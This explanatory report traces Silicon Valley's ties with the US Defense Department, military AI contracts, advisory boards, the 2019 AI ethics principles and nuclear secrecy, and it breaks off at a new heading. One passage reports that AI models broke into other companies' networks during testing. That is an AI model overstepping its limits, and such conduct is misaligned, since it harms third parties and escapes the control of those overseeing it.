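# Silicon Valley technologists and the US Defense Department: partnerships on military AI and nuclear security

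## How Silicon Valley and the Pentagon separated and reconnected

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence in the United States, and many of them work in or near Silicon Valley, the technology district south of San Francisco. The federal government decides how the armed forces use AI in war, and it alone holds the country's nuclear weapons. Over the past decade, officials have tried to bring the two sides together by buying commercial software, taking advice from technologists (engineers, researchers and technology executives from outside government), recruiting some of them into the military or government posts, and working with AI companies to find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Defense contracts supported much of the valley's early industry, but the two sides then drifted apart for some decades, and the present partnerships began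 as an attempt to repair the relationship.

### The institutions

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, runs the armed forces on a budget of nearly $1 trillion a year. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), set up in December 2021, spreads AI through the department and signed agreements with the leading AI companies in 2025. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows a presidential order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The office's programs and partnerships continue unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Outsiders may find the renamed office harder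 to follow. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts want it to publish the kind of information the CDAO used to supply.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has the narrower job of buying commercial technology quickly. It opened in 2015 in Mountain View, less than four miles from Google's headquarters.

The Energy Department, not the Defense Department, is responsible for US nuclear warheads. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) designs, builds and maintains them, and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The NNSA's three weapons laboratories are Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California, about an hour's drive from Silicon Valley.

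The main frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX). They sell mainly to businesses and the public. Defense technology firms such as Palantir and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, were built with the government in mind as a customer. Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and others founded Palantir in 2003 to sell software that sorts the data that intelligence agencies and the military collect. Its early funding included about $2 million from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture fund. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, Palantir's defense revenue has grown by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade, and the Defense Department has paid it at least $1.4 billion since 2008.

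### Defense money in the valley

Military contracts helped build Silicon Valley, though its executives have often told its story as one of free enterprise. Heinrich (2002), in *Cold War Armory*, traced how Frederick Terman, Stanford's dean of engineering, obtained Navy money after the Second World War for research on microwave tubes, which are used in radar and radar-jamming equipment. Terman then urged professors and students to start companies based on the results. One of these early firms, Varian Associates, won its first major contract in 1948, for tubes that went into atomic bomb fuses. In 1951 it became the first tenant of Stanford's industrial park, where a $1.5 million Defense Department loan paid for its laboratory.

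Missile work brought in far more people. Lockheed moved its missile division to Sunnyvale in 1956, and its workforce there grew from 200 to 25,000 by 1964 as it built Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear ballistic missile. Blank (2010), in *The Secret History of Silicon Valley Part 13*, counts 28,000 employees in 1965, nearly three times as many as Fairchild, then the valley's dominant semiconductor maker. Fairchild itself had drawn 80 percent of its first year's business from military systems.

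The chip makers left first because they found bigger customers. Heinrich found that by the 1970s the military accounted for only about a tenth of the semiconductor industry's sales. Intel released its 8086 processor in June 1978 and the military version two years later. Robert Noyce, one of Intel's founders, had disliked military research money since his time at Fairchild, and Intel took none for its processors. Firms that stayed with the armed forces became so specialized that they could sell to hardly anyone else. Lockheed's division drew about half its revenue from secret programs that the government did not officially acknowledge, which left it poorly prepared to sell commercial satellites. In the 1990s, Watkins-Johnson, a maker of electronic warfare equipment, tried to move into machinery for chip factories, but it gave up after several years because it did not know how to market to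 commercial customers.

By the 1980s, Silicon Valley had both a defense industry and a commercial one, and the commercial one was starting to play down its connection with the other. When antiwar protesters picketed local contractors in 1991, a spokesperson for the chip maker AMD, then the Defense Department's fifth-largest direct supplier of integrated circuits, worried about publicity that would make the company look like a major military supplier. The department also kept funding research. Its research agency, DARPA, paid for the Stanford project that led to the founding of Sun Microsystems, a leading maker of workstation computers, in 1982.

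### The 1993 dinner and the argument about it

Many people in defense technology date the break to a 1993 dinner at the Pentagon, where Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, hosted some two dozen heads of defense companies. Norman Augustine, who ran the contractor Martin Marietta, recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that when he asked Aspin why they were there, Aspin told him he would find out in about fifteen minutes and probably would not like it. Perry then told the guests that with the Cold War over, the budget could no longer support so many firms. The department would not choose the survivors, but it would reimburse some of the costs of merging. Augustine called the dinner "the Last Supper", and the name stuck.

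In the mergers that followed, the number of prime contractors in aerospace and defense fell from 51 to five during the 1990s, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, argues that the worst result was the loss of commercial inventors, a "Great Schism" between the department and Silicon Valley. His remedy is speed, competition and fewer rules.

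Margaret Mullins, a former adviser to a deputy secretary of defense, thinks this account gets the causes wrong. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) notes that Chrysler sold its defense division in 1982, and that by the late 1980s IBM and other firms with many civilian customers were declining to compete for defense contracts. After the dinner, the Clinton administration pushed harder than most to buy commercial products, and a 1994 law told procurement officers to prefer them wherever practicable. Some of the consolidation blamed on the dinner also happened before it. *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1998) used the same figure of 51, but for companies that had been separate in 1984, and described mergers as under way since 1986.

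Heinrich's figures for the chip makers support Mullins, since that part of the valley had turned to civilian customers twenty years before Perry spoke. The dinner probably sped up the mergers among weapons makers, but it poorly explains why software and internet companies stayed away. Perry is also an unlikely person to blame for the split, since he had founded a defense electronics company in Sunnyvale in 1964.

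The disagreement matters because each diagnosis leads to a different remedy. Sankar would strip away procurement rules, and his company stands to gain if the department does. Mullins replies that administrations of both parties have pursued commercial buying for thirty years without getting new technology quickly, and that the government first needs enough skilled staff to be a competent buyer. That record does not quite settle the disagreement. Mullins herself lists as one possible reason for the failure that the reforms did not go far enough, which is the reason Sankar would choose.

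### From the consumer internet to Ash Carter's speech

During the internet boom, founders of social networks and cloud computing companies earned so much from consumers and businesses that they had little reason to work with the Defense Department, which was a slow customer. The dislike of military work that had begun with Vietnam also grew stronger during the Iraq war. The department also had other priorities. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had taken huge shares of the defense budget, and that the technology effort had gone to what those wars needed, such as vehicles that could survive roadside bombs.

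In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that showed the extent of government surveillance, including spying inside technology companies' systems. The NSA reports to the defense secretary, so the leak caused anger at the Defense Department as well. Ash Carter, who became secretary in February 2015, told VICE News that the leak had raised "a barrier of suspicion" and made it harder to recruit the people he wanted.

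Carter, a physicist by training, went to Stanford on 23 April 2015 to ask Silicon Valley for a fresh start. No sitting defense secretary had spoken on the campus for two decades, according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter unveils cyber strategy* (2015). In his speech, Carter traced Apple's Siri to decades of DARPA research and Google's self-driving cars to a DARPA competition, according to the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*. He also announced a Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, which would put officers, civilian staff and local reservists in the valley to scout for technology and later help startups find military work. Carter also wanted technologists to serve for a year or two and then go home.

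In its first three years or so, DIUx awarded $354 million across 104 contracts, a small sum next to the department's research and development spending, which Carter had put at about $72 billion for 2015 alone. The unit mattered because it showed that the department could sign a commercial firm in months instead of years. The department made the unit permanent, dropped "experimental" from its name, and now gives it a budget of nearly $1 billion.

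Project Maven began in 2017 as the Defense Department's first attempt to build machine learning into intelligence work. Its software analyzed surveillance video and images, initially to monitor the Islamic State group. Google worked on the project but did not renew its contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018. Palantir, Amazon and others continued the work.

### The turn of 2024 to 2026

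Six years after that protest, the leading AI companies began working with the US defense and intelligence agencies. In November 2024 Anthropic joined Amazon and Palantir in a partnership to supply those agencies with AI. Chatham House's *Silicon Valley's national security pivot will only accelerate* (2024) attributed the change in attitude to rising international tension, a slowdown in ordinary venture investment, and the battlefield success of commercial products such as small drones and Starlink satellites. It also warned that letting big technology companies shape how the strongest military fights would concentrate unaccountable power. In 2025 the CDAO signed its agreements with frontier AI companies, and Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons. By the spring of 2026 Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and others had agreed to put their technology on classified networks, while Anthropic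 had fallen out with the department over the limits it wanted to keep on the use of its models.

The most visible product is GenAI.mil, a website that has offered commercial AI models to the department's staff since December 2025. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO and once ran Project Maven, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using it, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users across the department beforehand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Both figures come from Stanley, who is responsible for the program, and some weekly users may do no more than edit a memo. Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, which now has its own long-term funding and has Palantir as its main software integrator. The system combines sensor and intelligence feeds on one screen, where users identify targets, compare possible responses and track the results, according to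 ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

Investors have moved in the same direction. Venture investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Chatham House puts the total for 2021 to 2023 at $100 billion. It is far from certain that the two counts cover the same kinds of company, but if they do, investment in 2024 was below the average of the previous three years, and some of the 2025 increase was recovery.

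The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that the government set aside more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for nine AI firms that either hold recent CDAO awards or own large stakes in companies that do. That is well under one percent of the defense budget, and it covers all of the firms' work for the department, so the amount spent on AI models must be smaller.

### Why nuclear weapons involve two departments

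In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved the design and production of nuclear weapons from the Army to a civilian commission. The Energy Department took over the work in 1977, where the NNSA has run it since 2000. The Defense Department operates the delivery systems, which are the Navy's submarines with their Trident missiles and the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles. It also runs most of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that detect an attack, inform the president and carry launch orders.

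Silicon Valley has dealt with both the Defense Department and the Energy Department. In 1973 the Navy gave Lockheed's Sunnyvale division a $6.6 billion contract for the Trident I, a missile that carried eight nuclear warheads. The civilian weapons complex supplied the warheads. Heinrich found that in 1980 Intel licensed its 8080 processor free of charge to Sandia, an Energy Department laboratory, which produced a version that could withstand radiation. That chip went into the guidance system of the Army's Pershing II nuclear missile.

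Responsibility for secrets is divided between the Energy and Defense Departments in the same way, with some overlap. The law treats information about how to design or make a nuclear weapon as "Restricted Data", which is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The Energy Department has primary control of this information and grants its own clearance for it, the Q clearance. A presidential order governs most other military secrets, and the Defense Department clears its own people and contractors to see them. An engineer with a Defense clearance to work on a classified military network cannot read warhead designs with that clearance alone. An AI company that wants to know whether its model reveals such designs therefore has to go to the NNSA and its laboratories, while a company that hopes to sell missile-warning software has to go to the Defense Department.

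## What outside technologists know that the government does not

The Defense Department can buy a model from a frontier AI company without employing anyone who knows how that model tends to go wrong. Arguments for bringing in technologists usually start from this gap. Laid out as premises, the case runs:

1. Private companies build the most capable AI models.
2. Most of what anyone knows about how those models fail stays with the people who build them.
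3. The models change within months, so what officials learn about one soon goes out of date.
4. Officials who lack this knowledge may trust a model too much or too little, and in military work either mistake can cost lives.
5. The government has too few people of its own with this knowledge and cannot quickly hire more.

These premises support getting outside help, but they do not show that the help has to come from the companies that sell the models. Critics of the department's 2025 agreements dispute that it has to.

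### Who builds the models and who understands them

Private companies build most of the notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, counted 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies produced 87 on their own and universities one. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their biggest models. This makes it hard for outside researchers to reproduce a company's results or check its safety claims. The companies keep this information secret largely because they compete with one another, and they could tell the government far more than they publish.

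In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved far better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says the government was unprepared. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and weeks after the release the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to Mythos. IFP blames the gap between what companies and officials know. It also notes that warnings had circulated for over a year, so officials must have been surprised partly because they failed to act on what outsiders had told them.

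The pace of change is easier to document. By July OpenAI had followed GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that awarding a contract under the standard rules can take two years (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). Another official compared choosing an AI supplier today to choosing a search engine in the early 2000s, when an agency might have committed to AltaVista just before Google overtook it.

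The premise about misplaced trust has the least direct evidence, though GAO's interviews show officials struggling to judge what they buy. A team at Veterans Affairs had trouble writing criteria for choosing a vendor because it lacked technical expertise. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, acquired maintenance software with a chatbot that the vendor had added unasked. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), warned that service members may default to a machine's judgment unless they understand its limits.

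Signs of too little trust are harder to interpret. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the department claimed a 1,775 percent increase in AI use while adoption remained under 50 percent. Some nonusers may distrust the tools, and others may have no need for them.

### People and pay

Few new AI researchers go into government. Stanford HAI found that in 2024, 62.75 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry, 31.59 percent stayed in academia, and less than 5 percent went into government. In 2025, the maximum salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was about $195,200 in Washington. IFP estimates that the government would have to pay senior researchers more than that to compete with industry, and it can do so only through special hiring authorities.

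The Defense Department cannot reliably count the AI specialists it employs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills, so it could not forecast how many people it would need. The department promised to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. A year before that deadline, it had not given GAO any further updates.

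The CDAO division that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 positions as of February 2026. Two months later, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan remained unfinished. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

The government caused part of the shortage. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* described a wave of departures among the CDAO's leaders and technical staff from the start of the second Trump administration. The office also closed its chief technology officer's directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024, according to MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*. A CDAO official said the closure did little harm because every other directorate has its own technical staff. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact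 Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that about 10 percent of the Defense Department's civilian employees left in 2025 and that officials did not consistently analyze the effect. Outside experts are to some extent replacing people the government used to employ.

Some technical experts work for the government despite the low pay. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has a reputation for some of the best technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But in April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, so the experience that should have helped qualify him for the post also counted against him.

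The armed forces are also training their own people. The Marine Corps has placed six digital transformation teams inside its commands and plans two more, according to FedTech's *Digital Transformation Teams Are a Core Part of the Marines’ AI Strategy* (2026). Some Marines spend five months on an AI fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The fellowship will not teach them to build a frontier model, but it may make them more demanding customers.

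### What the government knows and companies do not

The Marine teams exist because programmers far from the mission tend to misunderstand it. Captain Christopher Clark, the AI lead in the Marines' data office, wants Marines to write small, disposable programs where the problem arises. An engineer in San Francisco may understand the model much better than Clark's teams do but not know which report a logistics officer needs by morning.

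Companies often do not learn how their products were used. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

The government also carries legal duties that a software supplier does not. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to call off attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and military lawyers have long applied those rules to real targets. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) reminded the department in July that it is responsible for constraining AI so that its use complies with US and international law. A commander who does not know a model's error rate may misjudge the risk to civilians, though an engineer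 cannot tell from that rate alone whether a particular strike would be lawful.

Much of the remaining knowledge is secret. Intelligence agencies know what adversaries are doing, and the nuclear laboratories hold the data from past weapons tests. Anthropic therefore built its filter for nuclear questions jointly with the NNSA. IFP thinks CAISI will likewise have to work with the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security to develop other government tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

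### What the 2025 agreements exchange

In July 2025, the CDAO announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and said it wanted to use the companies' "technology and talent". It also said the partnerships would help the companies understand national security needs (CDAO, 2025). The terms were not public until September 2026, when The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract papers it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

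All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision, under which the companies may receive test datasets built around military uses, briefings on the department's missions and the threats it faces, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they provide access to their best models, comment on the department's AI adoption strategy, and brief officials on how the models perform, case studies of their use, and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief officials, in both classified and unclassified settings, on how adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

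Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also take part in tabletop exercises with the department, in which players talk through an invented situation and decide at each stage what they would do. The format suits this partnership because an officer can describe what a commander would ask of a model, and an engineer can point out where the model would probably fail, before anyone relies on it in an operation. According to the contracts, the wider exchange is meant to refine the models for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Intercept's account includes no scenario or result from any exercise, so it is hard to tell whether the exercises have changed a product or a plan.

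The agreements also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict dangers their own products might create. The contracts' stated justification is that frontier AI companies are skilled at such forecasting and can see the next wave of models coming. The department wants the forecasts so that it can "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks of upcoming models. This reasoning is close to the second and third premises of the argument for outside expertise.

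The exchange also has commercial value for the companies. A supplier that has seen and commented on the department's plans for adopting AI is well placed to sell the department the next product.

The papers warrant some caution. The government blacked out many passages, including descriptions of work that it added later. The Justice Department's lawyer confirmed that one OpenAI document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The dispute concerned a clause on refusals, and nobody has publicly challenged the information-sharing terms.

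### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former systems safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the risk-forecasting clauses assign the forecasting to the wrong people. She told The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest. She finds that the forecasts the companies have published so far offer little evidence and favor risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. An arms race is a reason to buy more AI quickly, while a high error rate in a targeting tool is a reason to wait.

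More broadly, she objects to companies deciding which risks are acceptable in matters of life and death, calling it a "subversion of democratic processes". She also doubts that they are competent to decide, citing disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

The department has relied on suppliers' own figures before, with poor results. It depends largely on contractors for the data it uses to judge whether their prices are fair, and contractors must certify the most useful data as accurate, complete and current. Even so, its inspector general has issued more than 20 reports since 1998 on contractors who overcharged it, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The risk-forecasting terms that The Intercept quoted include no comparable certification, and a forecast is harder to audit than an invoice.

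A defender of the clauses can concede the conflict of interest and still want the forecasts, because they are meant to cover models that do not yet exist outside the company, and nobody else can warn the department about those. Companies also sometimes report things that hurt them. In its March 2026 lawsuit against the government, which the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026) reposted, Anthropic maintained that its model Claude cannot safely or reliably be used for autonomous lethal warfare, a position that had cost it government business. Khlaaf's own evidence about the break-ins comes partly from the companies' disclosures. An official who knows a company's interests can discount claims that serve them and take damaging admissions seriously.

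This reply works for what a company reports, but an official cannot discount a defect that the company never mentions. It also assumes that someone in government can weigh the forecasts, and the government is short of staff who can. Khlaaf's objection leaves the case for hearing from vendors largely intact, but it shows that the department needs more than their accounts. She proposes independent assessment.

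### Which tasks need the vendor

The government needs vendors to make forecasts about unreleased models and, in practice, to change how released ones behave. Officials who run some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that the quality of a vendor's service affects results more than the quality of the underlying algorithm. The government would depend less on vendors if companies handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to run. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that the government could do much more with the raw weights than with access to the model alone.

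Outsiders can test a finished model if they have access to it. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sister model Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK government's AI Security Institute found. When a model's weights are public, testers do not need the developer's permission. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, records that the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, in April 2026.

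University researchers and nonprofits can do a good deal of the remaining work. They can teach officers how models fail and review plans for adopting AI without trying to sell the products involved. They can also give unwelcome advice, as the computer scientist David Parnas did in 1985 when he told the Defense Department that it could never trust the software for its planned missile defense. The number of academic AI researchers is growing, since all of the recent increase in new AI PhDs has gone to academia. But university and nonprofit researchers need special access to examine the inner workings of a closed commercial model, and security clearances to see how the military uses it.

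That leaves government testers, who can in principle get both the access and the secrets. Congress and the executive branch have given them little support. IFP puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million, including a loan, and thinks the center needs $84 million a year. The British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center, which the administration has renamed to include "super intelligence", had no permanent leader and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. According to FedScoop, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the center's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know what it would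 need.

CAISI's founding mandate also directs it to lead unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Testing military uses on classified networks requires clearances. The Defense Department has had an independent office for testing equipment under realistic conditions since the 1980s, but it cut that office in half in 2025, which Khlaaf criticized in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute. The NSA is taking a larger part in the government's voluntary testing program and wants access to all AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. It has the clearances and the technical staff. Its testers would be independent of the companies selling the models, but not of the department that wants to use them, because the NSA answers to the defense secretary.

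## How technologists advise and join the Defense Department

The Defense Department can check what AI companies tell it through independent testing, or by bringing in technologists who answer to the department, at least while they work for it. Some write reports for boards and study groups. Others take a government job for a few years or serve part-time in uniform. A board's advice is not binding, and the official who asked for it can adopt, rewrite or ignore it.

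### Scientists with clearances

JASON is a group of several dozen scientists, mostly university professors, that has spent its summers since 1960 working on technical problems for the government. Members choose their successors and keep their academic posts. Most hold security clearances, some for nuclear weapons data, so they can check the calculations behind secret claims. The agency that pays for a study receives the report and decides how much of it to make public.

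In 2006, the advisory group JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' studies of how plutonium ages in pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. It concluded that most types of pit would last at least a century, which weakened the case for a large new factory to make replacements.

JASON's record on AI is weaker. In a January 2017 report for the Defense Department, it rightly warned that neural networks were hard to verify and open to attack, but it gave little weight to the prospect of general-purpose AI. OpenAI released its first GPT model the following year. In 2019 the department's research office declined to renew JASON's contract, and the NNSA kept the group going.

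### Boards and commissions

The Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, brought in business leaders. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included the financier and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. The board met in public, and the department took up several of its ideas, such as large-scale cloud computing, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

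Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its 15 commissioners included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In March 2021 they delivered a final report of more than 700 pages, urging the government to be ready to use AI in war by 2025, and the commission closed that October. It reported to Congress as well as the president, and Congress wrote several of its proposals into the annual defense acts, a route into law that no defense board has. The commission did much of its early work in private, until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the law on open advisory meetings applied to it.

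In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Innovation Board to merge with the Defense Science Board, which had advised on technical questions since 1956, to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented the merger as a way to fix delays caused by overlapping groups. According to the new board, the under secretary for research and engineering picks the study topics, and members respond with briefings and written reports. The 18 members listed on its website come largely from defense research. They include two former directors of DARPA and Michael Anastasio, who ran both the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories. A second round of appointments in May brought the total to 33, according to RedState's *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With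 Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* (2026).

The Defense Science Board used to meet in private, and the new Science, Technology and Innovation Board seems to do the same. Its three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May was closed to the public, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). Members can discuss secrets in a closed meeting, but outsiders cannot tell what they were asked or how they answered.

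The Defense Policy Board, founded in 1985, advises the secretary, the deputy secretary and the under secretary for policy on strategy, including the size and modernization of the armed forces. Hegseth removed the old members and named 15 new ones in June 2026, with the former trade representative Robert Lighthizer as chair. The Tribune's *Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen appointed to newly constituted US Defense Policy Board* lists the new members, who include Andreessen, cofounder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Theo Wold of Palantir; and Charles Richard, a retired admiral who once commanded the country's nuclear forces.

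### The AI principles of 2019 and what became of them

In July 2018, weeks after Google told its employees that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, the Defense Department asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for military AI. According to the board's *AI Principles*, board members held closed sessions with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in early 2019, and public hearings at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. They canceled the public hearing at Harvard because a government shutdown had closed the office that had to publish the notice. Heather Roff, an outside expert on the ethics of autonomous weapons, drafted the text with them. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians then scrutinized the draft.

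The consultation extended well beyond the department's supporters. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark took part for OpenAI, two years before they helped found Anthropic. An adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross and an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, also took part. According to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, board member Michael McQuade said the members had heard from people who think no military use of AI is ethical.

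The board delivered five principles in October 2019, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020. A comparison with the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* shows that his staff had changed the wording.

| Principle | The board's version, 2019 | The department's version, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and answer for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI | Department personnel use judgment and care, and answer for development, deployment and use |
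| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the systems, with methods and data that others can audit | "Relevant personnel" understand them, with the same provision for audit |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and robustness over a system's whole life, within a defined use | Test safety, security and effectiveness on the same terms |
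| Governable | Avoid unintended harm or disruption, and allow a person or an automatic mechanism to shut off a system that escalates or otherwise misbehaves | Avoid unintended consequences, and be able to shut off a system that misbehaves |

The department's version commits its staff more firmly, using "will" where the board had written "should". But it omits responsibility for outcomes and the reference to escalation, the danger that a system's behavior could widen a conflict. The board had already made a concession on whether the department should always be able to disable an AI system completely. It noted in a footnote that some existing weapons without AI cannot be called back after launch, and its members thought a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department.

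The department assigned its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO, to carry out the principles. A 2021 memo turned them into six working tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the tenets, told KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo set out what the department wanted done but lacked the force of a department instruction. As late as September 2025, CDAO's *Responsible AI* still included a promise that the department would not develop or deploy AI inconsistent with the 2020 principles.

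The council meant to coordinate responsible AI work across the Defense Department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026). Officials at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy followed on 9 January 2026, in a Department of War (2026) memo that never mentions the five principles. Under the heading of "responsible AI", Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies limit lawful military work. He ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Congress never made the five principles binding law, so nothing obvious protects them from a waiver. Defense One described the department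 as de-emphasizing the ethical use of AI, "if not abandoning" it.

For a review published in October, GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four said that their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

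A former senior defense official told Defense One that the policy language matters little if testing stays strict, because strict testing will keep bad software from reaching the troops. The official also thought the armed services had their own reasons to test well, even after Hegseth halved the department's independent testing office. That view is reasonable, but Hegseth's memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove. Parts of the old principles may survive under other names. A presidential directive in June required national security agencies to keep their AI reliable, robust and controllable, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*.

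The principles went from request to adoption in 19 months, which is fast for the department. The board also recommended official steps to make them last, but it had no power to ensure those steps were taken, and it no longer exists as a separate body.

### Temporary jobs and direct commissions

Unlike a board member, a technologist who takes a government post can draft policy, write software or run a program. Several arrangements let technologists take these posts temporarily. Universities and nonprofits can lend staff to an agency for up to two years at a time and may continue to pay part of their salaries. The department can also hire outside experts for up to five years without the usual competitive hiring process.

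The results of these efforts depend on whether the technologists stay. The Defense Digital Service, which opened in 2015 to bring engineers into the department for short tours, lost nearly all its staff to resignations in the spring of 2025. In his memo, Hegseth tried to reverse the outflow by ordering every part of the department to use its special hiring and pay authorities for AI jobs and to submit a hiring plan within 60 days. A month earlier, the government's personnel office had announced the US Tech Force, a program meant to place about 1,000 engineers in federal agencies for two years.

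The Army is also offering commissions to civilians in mid-career. Typically fewer than 50 people a year enter it as officers this way, mostly doctors, lawyers and chaplains. Under the expanded program, technologists with perhaps three to five years of experience can join as lieutenants or captains and serve in operational units, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*. They attend a short course in skills such as marksmanship and land navigation before their specialist training. These officers will have far less influence than a board member, but they will be present when a system fails in the field. (Companies also place their own engineers with military units, under contract.)

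### Detachment 201

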